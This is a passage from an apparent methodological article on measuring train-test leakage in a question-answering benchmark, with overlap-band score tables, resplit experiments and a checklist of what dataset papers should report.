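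Using a containment search with a cut-off of 0.5, the reviewer finds another 24 test articles whose text is largely in training under a different page ID. These add 120 questions, bringing the total to 760, or 31.7% of the test set. The reviewer then scores a nearest-neighbour program, the paper's model and a language model that never trained on the benchmark.

| Containment of the article in training | Questions | Nearest neighbour | Paper's model | Untrained model |
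|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 760 | 35% | 85% | 55% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 240 | 5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Below 0.1 | 1,400 | 5% | 59.6% | 50% |
| All | 2,400 | 14.5% | 67.9% | 51.6% |

The nearest-neighbour program does well only on the exposed questions. The paper's model scores 85% on them and 60% on the other 1,640, a gap of 25 points. The untrained model has a gap of 5 points, so the exposed questions are slightly easier, and overlap accounts for the remaining 20 points or so. Exposed questions make up 31.7% of the test set, so overlap adds about 6.3 points to the overall score, which suggests a score of about 61.6% without it. The two lower bands have similar scores, so there is no sign that the cut-off of 0.5 missed many harmful copies.

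Finally, the reviewer draws ten new splits that keep versions and copies of a page together and ten that divide saved articles at random, all with the same number of training questions. The model averages 62% on the first kind (range 59% to 65%) and 68% on the second. This gap is consistent with the result from the bands, so about 6 points of the published score probably come from leakage. Neither method would detect leakage from facts that different articles share or from articles that the model read in pretraining.

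### What a dataset paper should report

Most of this work would be unnecessary if dataset papers gave the right details. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) is a good example. The task is to predict when students will drop out. The paper states that no enrolment appears in both partitions but all seven course modules do, and that the scores should therefore be read as performance on new enrolments in familiar courses.

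A dataset paper should report:

- the unit it kept whole, and what the makers expect to be new when people use a model
- the group key of every sample, with the page ID, revision ID and date where they exist
- which revisions it kept, and how it treated renamed, merged and deleted pages
- how it searched for copies, the threshold, how many it found and what it did with them
- the number of samples, source documents and groups in each partition, and the size of the largest group
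- what the partitions still share, such as templates, publishers or annotators
- the score of a nearest-neighbour baseline, and model scores by similarity to training
- the assignment of every sample and the code that checks it, with hashes in place of any documents it cannot release
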